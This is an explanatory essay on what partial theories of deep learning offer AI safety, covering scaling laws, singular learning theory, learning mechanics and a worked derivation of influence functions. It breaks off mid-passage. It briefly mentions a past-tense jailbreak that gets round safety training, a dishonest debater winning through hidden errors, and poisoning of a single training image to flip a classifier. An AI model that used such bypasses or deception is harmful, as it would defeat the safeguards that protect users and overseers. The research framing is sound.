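# What an incomplete theory of deep learning yields for AI safety

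## What a theory of deep learning tries to predict

Deep learning is the technique behind today's chatbots, image generators and software-writing agents. An engineer starts with a neural network, a flexible mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable settings. An automatic procedure then tunes the settings until the network does well on a set of examples. The trained network often works very well, but nobody can predict exactly what a network will learn. A predictive theory of deep learning would let someone work this out before training, using the data, the network's design (its architecture) and the training procedure. Researchers have sought such a theory for decades and have only pieces of one. Some of them now want it for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

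### How training works

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers, adds a list of numbers, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result (a common choice turns negative values into zero). The numbers in those matrices and lists are the network's parameters, or weights. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) puts their number at up to trillions. The weights start out random, so the network's output is worthless at first.

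To improve it, training needs a score for how badly the network is doing, and this score is the loss. A language model predicts the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. If it gave one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter at once, which direction would lower the loss, and moves each parameter a small step that way:

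$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the direction noisy, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent. The learning rate, batch size and layer width are hyperparameters, which people choose largely by trial and error.

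Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to instructions. A related technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model on people's preferences between answers. Engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training, so researchers can go back and see when a behaviour appeared. Checkpoints also help predict how a training run will turn out. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on forecasting which passages a model would memorise, in which checkpoints from partway through training gave better forecasts than smaller, fully trained models.

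### Why labs can build what they cannot predict

People can train a network by gradient descent without knowing what it is learning, because the method uses only a loss and its slope, and a computer can calculate both.

Training is hard to predict because billions of parameters affect one another nonlinearly and respond to data whose structure nobody has managed to describe. This is so even though, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out, a researcher can record every weight, gradient and intermediate value in a training run, which is more than most sciences can hope for. The essay *Thoughts on learning mechanics* describes deep learning as the reverse of physics, where researchers usually found the special cases before the general law. In deep learning, people wrote the general law themselves (the update rule above) but lack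 the simpler descriptions that would make it useful.

Labs predict one thing well, the loss. Within a family of architectures, the final loss falls as a power law in the computation, data and parameters used in training, so each tenfold increase in computation, for example, cuts the loss by about the same factor. Engineers fit these scaling laws to small runs and extrapolate to larger ones. According to Biderman and colleagues, labs use this method to plan large runs and notice early when one deviates from the prediction, and recent work has extended it to some benchmark scores.

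But the loss is an average over all the data, so it can hide changes in individual skills. In one result that Biderman and colleagues cite, splitting a smooth loss curve by type of example revealed separate, sudden gains in particular skills. Researchers call such abrupt changes phase transitions, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives them as the reason extrapolation fails for individual capabilities. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare the situation to industrial chemistry, where engineers also control the ingredients and conditions to hit a target. But chemists know the properties of the product in advance, whereas AI engineers know only roughly how low the loss will be.

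### Why safety researchers want more than a loss curve

The worry is that two networks can do equally well on every test and still behave differently afterwards. In the standard example, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level, so "go to the coin" and "move right" fit the training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, they found that the agent had learned to move right.

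More testing of the same kind would not have exposed this, because every test level drawn from the same source would have had its coin on the right. Researchers also can't infer much about what a network has learned from a good fit to the training data, because many very different solutions can fit the same data. As Levine recounts, large networks can reach zero training error even when the labels are pure noise, and a two-layer network with only $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. Researchers find out which solution training reached by examining the network afterwards. For example, networks that learn clock arithmetic (addition where the numbers wrap around) combine waves of a few frequencies, and even in this tiny, well-studied case the frequencies vary from one random start to the next.

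*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists several ways a model with low training loss could still act unsafely: the inputs change, an adversary writes a worst-case prompt, the reward was badly specified, human oversight fails, or the network has developed a hidden optimiser. The coin is a harmless example of changed inputs.

The other reason concerns how developers currently do alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that nearly all current methods, from fine-tuning on good examples to RLHF to training on a written set of principles, amount to changing the data the model learns from. Developers have no account of how that data produces behaviour, so they choose data, test the model and choose again. This works surprisingly well for turning a text predictor into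 an assistant, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues grant, but the results are fragile. Further fine-tuning on harmless data can remove a model's safety training, and in some cases a user could get round it by putting a forbidden question in the past tense.

Biderman and colleagues name three abilities a theory would add, each harder to achieve than the one before: forecasting a model's properties from its training setup, intervening in a run that is heading toward a bad result, and designing a run that reliably produces the properties one wants. They also caution that a curve fitted to past runs may forecast a property well even though nobody understands what drives it, in which case nobody knows when the curve will fail.

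The founders of Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, say that a very complete theory of deep learning would make some alignment problems trivial, because one could rule out certain outcomes by looking at the training data and the optimiser. They do not expect to get that far, but aim to improve today's understanding enough to give principled reasons for thinking that a model's good behaviour in situations developers control will carry over to those they don't.

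### Three programmes

One approach simplifies the network until the mathematics can be solved. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output on input $x$ with parameters $\theta$, and keep only the straight-line part of its dependence on the parameters around their starting values $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

This linearised network trains the way linear regression does. Its behaviour depends on the neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$, which measures how far a training step on example $x'$ shifts the output on $x$. For certain infinitely wide networks the description is exact, and theorists can calculate the test error accurately. But in this limit the network's internal representations hardly change, so it learns no new features, unlike real networks,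 and the theory tends to overstate how much data learning takes. Theorists later found that features do change in another infinite-width limit, where the last layer shrinks in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width. This led to the maximal update parameterisation, a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width so that settings tuned on a small model also work on a large one. The linear description is still useful, and Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models stays close to it.

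Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades, starts from the fact that many parameter settings of a neural network compute the same function. It is a theory of Bayesian learning, so it follows a posterior, a probability distribution over parameter settings that favours those with low loss on the data, rather than a single set of parameters adjusted step by step. The posterior concentrates where near-optimal settings are plentiful. The learning coefficient measures how plentiful they are, and a lower coefficient means a simpler solution. With limited data, the posterior can favour a simple solution over a more accurate, more complicated one, and switch only as the data grow. This matters for safety because the simple solution could be a shortcut and the complicated one what the designers meant, a case Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues ask the reader to imagine.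 Labs, however, train by gradient descent, and whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way is an open question. Some encouraging evidence comes from small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) that learned to do linear regression from examples in their input. They first approached a general solution and then moved to a memorised one with a higher estimated coefficient, the order the Bayesian account would suggest, though in that experiment the simple solution was the good one. Timaeus, a research group that applies the theory to alignment, has scaled techniques derived from it to models with billions of parameters.

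The broadest programme is also the newest in name. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues, fourteen researchers in all, gathered a good deal of existing work under the heading "learning mechanics". They chose the name to echo classical and statistical mechanics, and they offer five lines of evidence that a theory is on its way:

1. Some simplified networks have exact solutions. If one removes the nonlinear functions from a deep network, one can (with suitable starting weights and data) calculate its whole course of training, and it turns out to pick up the strongest correlations in the data first and the weaker ones later.
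2. Taking width or depth to infinity makes large networks tractable, much as the ideal gas law comes from imagining infinitely many particles and still describes a real balloon.
3. Simple laws hold for some measured quantities. Scaling laws are the famous case. Another concerns the sharpness of the loss, the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction). When gradient descent uses the full dataset at every step, sharpness typically climbs to about $2/\eta$ and hovers there. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, anything steeper would make the steps overshoot by more each time.
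4. Theorists can separate hyperparameters from one another and explain them. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps, for instance, often leaves the path of training almost unchanged.
5. Different systems end up alike. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same initial noise.

The theory Simon and colleagues have in mind deals mainly with coarse averages over many weights and examples, and they do not want it to describe everything. They divide the study of networks into a physics, a biology and a psychology, the last covering a model's capabilities, personality and goals, and they place learning mechanics furthest from the psychology. This is a problem for safety, because "will it go for the coin?" is a psychological question.

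### How far off a frontier model is

Even for scaling laws, the field's best regularity, no theory can reliably derive the exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings, so engineers measure them. Simon and colleagues expect that extending theory to large language models will be difficult and take considerable time.

Levine's list of open problems, from September 2026, gives a better sense of how far the theory is from frontier models. One problem is a one-dimensional version of the coin game. A two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate good play, with the coin placed at random in a small fraction of the training episodes. The problem is to predict how likely the network is to end up following "move right". For linear policies, a theorem gives the answer, which depends on how the input is encoded. For networks of finite width, Levine lists the question as open,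 even at width two. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, has billions of parameters or more and a training set that no one has read.

Many people outside the field doubt that the gap is closing. *Quick paper review*, an AI safety researcher's response to Simon and colleagues, accepts that there will be some theory but finds the applications weak. The reviewer objects that the work has so far mostly explained things people already knew from experiment, and that engineers who train language models report little use for it. The reviewer counts the rules for scaling hyperparameters as only a partial exception, because people could have found them by experiment or with rough arguments from toy models. Learning mechanics is also not meant to recover the algorithm inside any particular network, which is what an auditor would want. The reviewer soon became slightly more hopeful,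 at least about the mean-field work on very wide networks. The criticism of the applications still matters most here, because a theory this far from its goal has to be useful in some other way for now.

### By-products

The other way is through by-products, which are methods, measurements or results that come out of work on a theory and are useful even if the theory is never completed. Simon and colleagues describe a similar idea, "local theories", which explain one small piece of deep learning and help practitioners only with that piece.

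Four uses of deep learning theory bear on safety. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, so someone who finds a model misbehaving can look for the examples responsible. Some attribution methods use the neural tangent kernel. Complexity measurement relies on singular learning theory, whose local learning coefficient indicates how simple or complicated a solution training has reached. Data reweighting reverses attribution by starting from a desired change in the model and working out which examples should count for more or less when it trains again. The fourth is experimental design. Most safety experiments use models much smaller than the ones people worry about, and a theory of how training changes with size can help researchers design small experiments whose results still hold in large models.

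## The argument that an unfinished theory still pays

Simon and colleagues make the argument for by-products in reply to an objection. Theorists so far understand only very simple networks, the objection goes, so a first-principles account of a large language model is surely out of reach. Simon and colleagues grant the difficulty, but they hope that understanding some of the building blocks will be useful before anyone can explain a whole model, and they think this has already started to happen. Applied to safety, the reasoning goes like this:

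1. Work on a theory of deep learning produces local theories, each of which covers one part of training.
2. People can use a local theory without having a theory of the whole.
3. Some local theories lead to tools that make AI systems safer.
4. So the work has value for safety even if nobody is likely to finish the theory.

Simon and colleagues argue that local theories exist and are useful in general. The claim that some of these theories help with safety needs separate evidence. Even if every step of the argument is correct, the conclusion is only that the work has some value, which might not justify the resources it requires.

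### Examples of local theories

Simon and colleagues give four examples: scaling laws, rules for setting hyperparameters, data attribution based on the neural tangent kernel, and optimisers, which turn gradients into changes in the parameters.

The hyperparameter rules fit the argument best. Theorists wrote the learning rate as $\eta = \eta_0 \cdot \text{width}^c$ and asked which exponents $c$ keep training stable and let the network learn features as the width goes to infinity. The answer became part of the maximal update parameterisation. In one experiment with transformers of different widths, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the usual scaling, but hardly changed under the new rules. Engineers can use these rules even though the theory concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain why they work so well at the widths used in practice.

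Optimisers support the argument less clearly. Theoretical ideas motivated several recent ones, but Simon and colleagues also list the question of why some work better than others as an open problem. Scaling laws support it even less clearly, because they came from experiment and the theory followed. Kernel-based attribution does come from theory, since it relies on the linear approximation behind the neural tangent kernel.

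Simon and colleagues also expect a less direct benefit. Once scientists find the right basic objects in a field, they can ask better practical questions, much as knowing about atoms helped nearly every other science. This may well be true of deep learning, but it is hard to count as a by-product until someone can point to a better question that came from knowing those objects.

### The case from singular learning theory

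Jesse Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, both founding members of Resolution, have made a similar case for singular learning theory. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) proposed studying how structure forms inside a network during training by looking for phase transitions. The possible "profound" benefit would be to use the history of these transitions to work out what program the finished network runs. The "mundane" benefit would be to detect when a structural change happens and which weights it involves, so that people testing the model know when and where to look. Ideally, developers could then step in before a dangerous capability forms, or stop the training run.

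The mundane version needs much less theory, but it isn't safe from the theory's failures. Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways their programme could go wrong:

- Only a small share of the important structure forms in transitions.
- Transitions happen so often that nobody can pick out the ones that matter.
- Each transition involves most of the network.
- The structures that form are too isolated from one another to add up to an understanding of the model.

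The last of these would not rule out an alarm for sudden changes, which is useful even without an overall picture. If each transition involved most of the network, people would still know when to look, though not where. If transitions happened constantly, the alarm would go off constantly. Rare transitions might be less of a problem than they seem. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the proposal that a network changes slowly enough between transitions for people to see where it is heading, so the sudden changes are the ones they most need to catch.

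In episode 31 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2024), Murfet gave a more general reason for working on theory. Researchers get roughly as much out of experiments as they put in, Murfet said, whereas a theoretical advance can suddenly make sense of many things at once. Murfet also suspected that a lack of theory may be holding back alignment in a way that it never held back AI capabilities. If the benefits of theory come this unevenly, having few by-products so far is only weak evidence about what will come later, which also makes the claim hard to check.

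By 2025 there were more concrete tools to point to. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, said openly that the theory is incomplete, so researchers have to check whether its Bayesian predictions hold in networks trained the ordinary way. To see how a tool can come out of this, take some measurable property $\phi$ of a model, such as its loss on a particular test example, and average it over the posterior. Then mix a small amount $h$ of different data into the training distribution. For small $h$, the new average is approximately

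$$\langle \phi \rangle_h \approx \langle \phi \rangle_0 + h\,\chi, \qquad \chi = \left.\frac{d\langle \phi \rangle_h}{dh}\right|_{h=0}$$

The number $\chi$ is a susceptibility. If the change in the data gives one training example slightly more weight, and $\phi$ is the loss on another example, the result is a Bayesian influence function. To estimate either, researchers need a way to sample parameter settings near the trained ones. They don't need a theory that predicts what the network will learn, or even an explanation of why the sampling works. In 2024 Murfet called it a mystery that Langevin sampling measures the local learning coefficient accurately, even in networks with the nonlinear functions removed.

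### What the bet is worth

A simple piece of accounting helps to separate the disagreements:

$$\text{value} = p \times F + \sum \min(b, k) - C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the programme ends in a full theory, $F$ is what that theory would be worth, and $C$ is what the programme costs. Each by-product is worth $b$ and would cost $k$ to get some other way. The sum runs over all by-products.

The formula uses the smaller of $b$ and $k$ because a programme should get credit only for what it adds. Suppose a tool is worth 12. If a team of experimenters could have built it for 3 without the theorists, the theorists get credit only for saving that 3. If the experimenters would have needed to spend 20, nobody would have built the tool that way, and the theorists get credit for the full 12.

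Suppose $C = 10$, $p = 0.05$, $F = 100$ and there is a single by-product with $b = 12$. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The chance of a full theory contributes 5, which covers half the cost. If $k = 3$, the total is $5 + 3 - 10 = -2$, and the programme loses money. If $k = 9$, the total is $5 + 9 - 10 = +4$. The tool is equally useful in both cases, and the totals differ only because of what it would have cost people to get it elsewhere. The programme breaks even at $k = 5$.

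In this example, the by-product alone doesn't make the programme worthwhile. With $k = 9$ and no chance of a full theory, the total is −1. But a 1% chance of a full theory would be enough to break even, compared with 7% when $k = 3$. More by-products would also raise the total, and two that would each have cost 3 to get elsewhere bring it to +1.

People who argue for theory tend to focus on $b$ by showing that a tool is useful. Critics often focus on $k$, for example when they object that engineers could have found the hyperparameter rules by experiment. Both can be right, because a tool can be useful even if engineers could have found it without theory.

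Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, has a good example of a low $k$. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes work on whether Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, recognises when it is being tested. The researchers understood very little of the model's internals, yet they could steer it effectively by adding a chosen vector to its internal activity. Partial understanding was enough, which fits the argument for by-products. But the best vector came from comparing one pair of prompts, not from sparse autoencoders. The field had spent enormous effort on that technique, which breaks a network's activity into simpler features.

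The formula also leaves some things out. It treats by-products and the full theory as separate, but by-products can help produce the theory. Timaeus (2025) works on near-term applications partly because they test and refine its techniques on real systems, which should raise $p$ if the theory is sound. The value of a by-product may also depend on progress elsewhere. The founders of Resolution say that singular learning theory might show developers when to intervene during training, but not what behaviour to aim for, and they look to research on supervising AI systems for that. Finally, the formula has no term for harm, so it would overvalue a tool that speeds up AI development more than it helps safety.

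### Four tests for a by-product

A useful tool doesn't belong in the sum just because a theorist has worked on it. It has to meet four conditions.

An application counts as a benefit of an unfinished theory only if it works without the full theory. Hoogland hopes that researchers will eventually be able to start from the values and abilities they want in a model and work back to the training data that would produce them, as materials scientists can already do for some properties of materials. Doing this reliably would take something close to a complete theory, so its value belongs in $F$. A much smaller step that people can try now is to use measured susceptibilities to give a few examples more weight.

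The theory must also have produced the tool. Scaling laws don't clearly meet this condition, and neither does a well-known result about AI debate, a proposed way of supervising very capable systems by having two of them argue in front of a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, described the result in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Human debaters argued over physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problems. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. Researchers can easily model this flaw mathematically, but they discovered it by watching people debate. Meeting the condition doesn't settle $k$, since theorists may simply have reached a tool before experimenters did.

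The tool must also serve safety. Watanabe's work on singular learning theory produced the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, a criterion for comparing statistical models that Murfet says statisticians use widely. This by-product is useful without a finished account of deep learning, but it has no particular connection to AI safety. Optimisers have a similar problem, because a better one helps anyone who trains a model, for whatever purpose.

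Finally, the tool must be ready in time to affect the systems people are worried about. Resolution's founders think superintelligence could come within a few years. Early in 2025, Timaeus set a goal of showing concrete safety improvements in frontier models within 6 to 12 months, which at least let outsiders check whether it met the deadline.

Hoogland's favourite historical comparison, the steam engine, is less encouraging on this point. After a boiler explosion in Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests and wrought iron instead of cast iron. It also asked for research into the underlying laws. Thermodynamics later mattered a great deal, but it took decades to develop. The measures engineers could use immediately came from experience.

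### If safety needs a guarantee

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the steam engine to support a stronger claim, that deep understanding is necessary once people push a technology far beyond its normal conditions. Taken further, this becomes an objection to the case for by-products, that safety needs a guarantee and only a complete theory could give one, so a collection of useful tools would not be enough. Resolution's founders describe a similar ideal, in which people would build superintelligence only after developing a method for building it and a proof that it was safe, but they expect to settle for much less. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who reviewed the 2023 proposal by Hoogland and colleagues, wanted the theory to identify conditions that would guarantee correct generalisation, or at least rule out catastrophic failures. Kosoy thought two pieces were missing: a link between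 ideal Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and an account of what is special about neural network architectures.

Singular learning theory itself helps to show how much a guarantee would require. Take again the simple shortcut that the posterior can prefer to the intended solution when data are limited. If the shortcut's loss is higher by $\delta$ and its local learning coefficient is lower by $\Delta\lambda$, then, ignoring smaller terms, the posterior prefers it as long as the number of training examples $n$ satisfies

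$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\delta}$$

With a loss difference of 0.001 and a complexity difference of 50 (invented numbers again), the posterior favors the shortcut until there are about 670,000 examples. A guarantee would require knowing both numbers for every dangerous shortcut, including the ones nobody has thought of, and knowing that gradient descent favors the same solution as the posterior. Measuring the local learning coefficient of a trained network gives the complexity of only the solution that training found.

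For someone who values only guarantees, the middle term of the formula is zero. The total in the example above is then $5 - 10 = -5$, whatever $k$ is. But such a person probably also values a full theory far more. If $F$ were 1,000, a 5% chance of success would be worth 50, and the programme would be worth funding even without by-products. The by-product argument therefore matters most to people who think partial safety measures are worth having and who doubt that the chance of a full theory justifies the cost.

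Even on the strict view, by-products have some uses. They can reveal faults, as when an attribution method finds poisoned data, though finding none doesn't prove the data are clean. Partial theory can also rule out bad plans. Irving hopes to show AI companies an obstacle to one of their training methods by proving, in a simplified setting, which algorithms fail and which succeed. A single counterexample can refute a claimed guarantee, and finding one doesn't require a complete theory. A company could still reasonably ask whether the simplified setting resembles its own.

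By-products might also support conditional guarantees. Resolution wants to prove that certain ways of training an AI system reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training and data and some assumptions about how training behaves. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't plan to prove them for neural networks without those assumptions. Learning theory could help check the assumptions. For example, a debate between AI systems might be safe if both play the best possible strategy, but that doesn't help if practical training never leads them to it. Resolution's founders accept that the assumptions may not strictly hold in real systems, so the proofs would give better evidence that those systems are safe, but not a guarantee.

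## Influence functions: estimating the effect of one training example

The surest way to find out whether a training example caused a model to misbehave is to remove the example and train again. Testing every example in a dataset of a million this way would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the result of each run from the model already trained. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to see how much a fitted model depends on single data points, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

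### Deriving the formula

Write $\ell(z,w)$ for the loss on example $z$ at parameters $w$, and $J(w)$ for the sum of the losses over the training set. Suppose training has found the parameters $w^*$ that minimise $J$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $J(w) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,w)$ instead. Setting $\epsilon = 1$ would add a second copy of the example, and $\epsilon = -1$ would remove it. The optimum now depends on $\epsilon$, and at the optimum the slope is zero:

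$$\nabla J(w(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, w(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, then set $\epsilon$ to zero. The first term becomes $H\,dw/d\epsilon$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$ at $w^*$. The second becomes $\nabla\ell(z,w^*)$, because everything else in it carries a factor of $\epsilon$ and vanishes. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

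$$\frac{dw}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z,w^*)$$

Usually the question is about some property $\phi$ of the model, such as its loss on a test example. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell$$

This is the influence of $z$ on $\phi$, and multiplying it by −1 predicts the effect of removing $z$. (Many papers average the loss over $n$ examples instead of summing it. The Hessian is then $n$ times smaller and removal means $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the prediction is the same.)

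The gradient $\nabla\ell$ describes how the example's loss changes with the parameters. If the model already fits the example perfectly, the gradient is zero and the example has no influence, whereas a badly fitted outlier can have a lot. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. The same gradient moves them only slightly in directions where the total loss rises steeply, but a long way where it is nearly flat. The factor $\nabla\phi$ picks out the movements that affect the property in question. The minus sign is there because extra weight on an example moves the optimum towards a lower loss on that example.

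Leaving out the inverse Hessian can make influence estimates quite misleading. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and asked which training images helped it classify a particular 7 correctly. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt. With it, many of the 7s turned out to hurt, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

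### Four numbers

Take the smallest possible model, a single number $w$, and fit it to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$. The optimum is the mean, 4. Each example adds 1 to the second derivative, so the Hessian is 4. The gradient for the 10 is $w - x = -6$, which gives

$$\frac{dw}{d\epsilon} = -\tfrac14 \times (-6) = 1.5$$

The formula therefore predicts that removing the 10 will move $w$ by −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

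The difference is first-order error. In this case one can solve for the optimum exactly:

$$w(\epsilon) = 4 + \frac{6\epsilon}{4+\epsilon}$$

The influence function extrapolates along the tangent to this curve from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = -1$, but the curve gets steeper over that interval. Removing the 10 removes both its gradient and its contribution to the Hessian. The remaining Hessian is 3, so the true change in $w$ has size $6/3 = 2$. With $n$ examples, the formula predicts $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, which is 75% here but 99.9% with a thousand examples.

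The estimate is less accurate for larger removals. If both the 3 and the 10 are removed, the two predictions add up to −1.25, half the true change of −2.5. A curved $\phi$ adds another error. If $\phi$ is the loss on a new value of 5, the formula predicts that removing the 10 will raise the loss by 1.5, but the loss actually rises by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5.

The formula still ranks the four numbers correctly, because the predicted change in $w$ is 75% of the true change for each of them. A correct ranking is often enough for someone looking for the example responsible, which is why researchers usually judge influence functions by their correlation with the results of retraining.

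### From four numbers to a network

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoid building it by computing only its products with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Repeating such multiplications gives a good approximation to $H^{-1}\nabla\phi$, which they have to compute only once for each behaviour they want to explain. Each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product, far less computation than a training run.

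They checked the predictions by retraining. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples.

Koh and Liang also tested possible uses of the method. In one experiment, they removed most of the young children from a dataset of diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital. Three of the four children left had been readmitted, so the model wrongly predicted readmission for many other children. Those four children had the highest influence scores for one such error, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Koh and Liang also used the same mathematics to attack an image classifier. Targeting one test image at a time, they changed a single training image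 in ways invisible to the eye, which flipped the classifier's answer on 57% of the test images it had got right.

### What goes wrong

The derivation assumed that the loss has a single lowest point, that training reached it, and that retraining would reach it again. None of these assumptions is generally true of neural networks.

Suppose the model of the four numbers has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $a + b$. Every pair that sums to 4 is now optimal. The Hessian is zero along the line joining these pairs, so it has no inverse and the formula is undefined. Neural networks have a great deal of this redundancy, which is the starting point of singular learning theory.

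Engineers also stop training before the optimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The loss may then curve downwards in some directions, and retraining mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training longer. Suppose training on the four numbers stopped at $w = 3.5$. Removing the 1 and training to the end raises $w$ by 1.5, to 5, but training to the end on all four numbers would have raised it by 0.5 anyway.

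The third problem is that two training runs on identical data produce different models, because the starting weights and batches are random. *f-INE* (2025) reports that just reshuffling the data produces large discrepancies in influence scores and in the scores from two related attribution methods.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured how much such problems reduce the accuracy of influence estimates. They began with a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on measurements of iris flowers. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular and the correlation fell to 0.508. This is expected because the penalty adds curvature in every direction. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from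 0.82 to 0.56, and adding depth also lowered it.

Influence estimates were generally less accurate for larger image models. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the estimates and the retraining results for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a small network and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15 for both of the test images used. But the ImageNet retraining results were themselves unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through all the data, without removing any images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million.

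### Repairing the Hessian

The simplest fix is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, adding a small number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. In the model with two parameters, $\lambda = 0.01$ makes the matrix invertible, and the predicted change in $a + b$ when the 10 is removed is −1.498, almost the same as before. Damping works here by choosing the smallest parameter change among the many that would suffice. Too much damping shrinks the predicted change, which would be −1 with $\lambda = 4$. Koh and Liang used damping for their small network, which had not finished training.

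If the loss curves sharply downwards somewhere, a small $\lambda$ isn't enough. The Gauss-Newton approximation removes the negative curvature. For a network with one parameter and output $f(w)$, the second derivative of the loss $L(f(w))$ has two parts:

$$L''(f)\,f'(w)^2 + L'(f)\,f''(w)$$

The first part is never negative for the usual losses, which are convex in the network's output. The Gauss-Newton approximation drops the second part, which can have either sign. This amounts to treating the network as linear in its parameters near the trained values, much as the neural tangent kernel does near the starting values. The resulting matrix, $G$, can still have flat directions, but $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse. For language models with the standard loss, $G$ equals the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly.

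$G$ is as large as the Hessian, so big models need a further approximation. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, uses the structure of a layer. For a single input, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors: the layer's inputs, $a$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, $s$. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and treats $a$ and $s$ as statistically independent. A layer's part of $G$ is then approximately

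$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$$

Here $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so a computer has to invert only the two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $A$ and $S$ have a million entries each, compared with a trillion in the full block.

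EK-FAC refines K-FAC by keeping its directions (the eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$) but remeasuring the curvature along each one. Damping then only requires adding $\lambda$ to each measured curvature.

### The question the repaired formula answers

These repairs make the formula computable, but they also change what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

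- Retraining from scratch can end at a different optimum from retraining that starts at the trained parameters, and the formula describes only what happens near the trained parameters.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- Retraining a model that had not finished training also trains it for longer.
- The formula replaces a curve with its tangent.
- The software solves for the inverse only approximately.

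In experiments on several kinds of network, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues regard these three as differences between questions rather than mistakes. They wrote down the question that the damped Gauss-Newton formula does answer, and named its solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If training stopped at $w_s$, the PBRF is the $w$ that minimises

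$$\sum_i D_i(w, w_s) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_s\rVert^2$$

The term $D_i$ penalises any change in the model's prediction on training example $i$. For squared error, it is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. So the PBRF describes what happens if the weight of one example changes while the parameters and the predictions on the training data stay as close as possible to their original values.

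To compare the two questions, Bae and colleagues deleted random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that classify handwritten digits. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with the actual change in test loss under three definitions of "actual".

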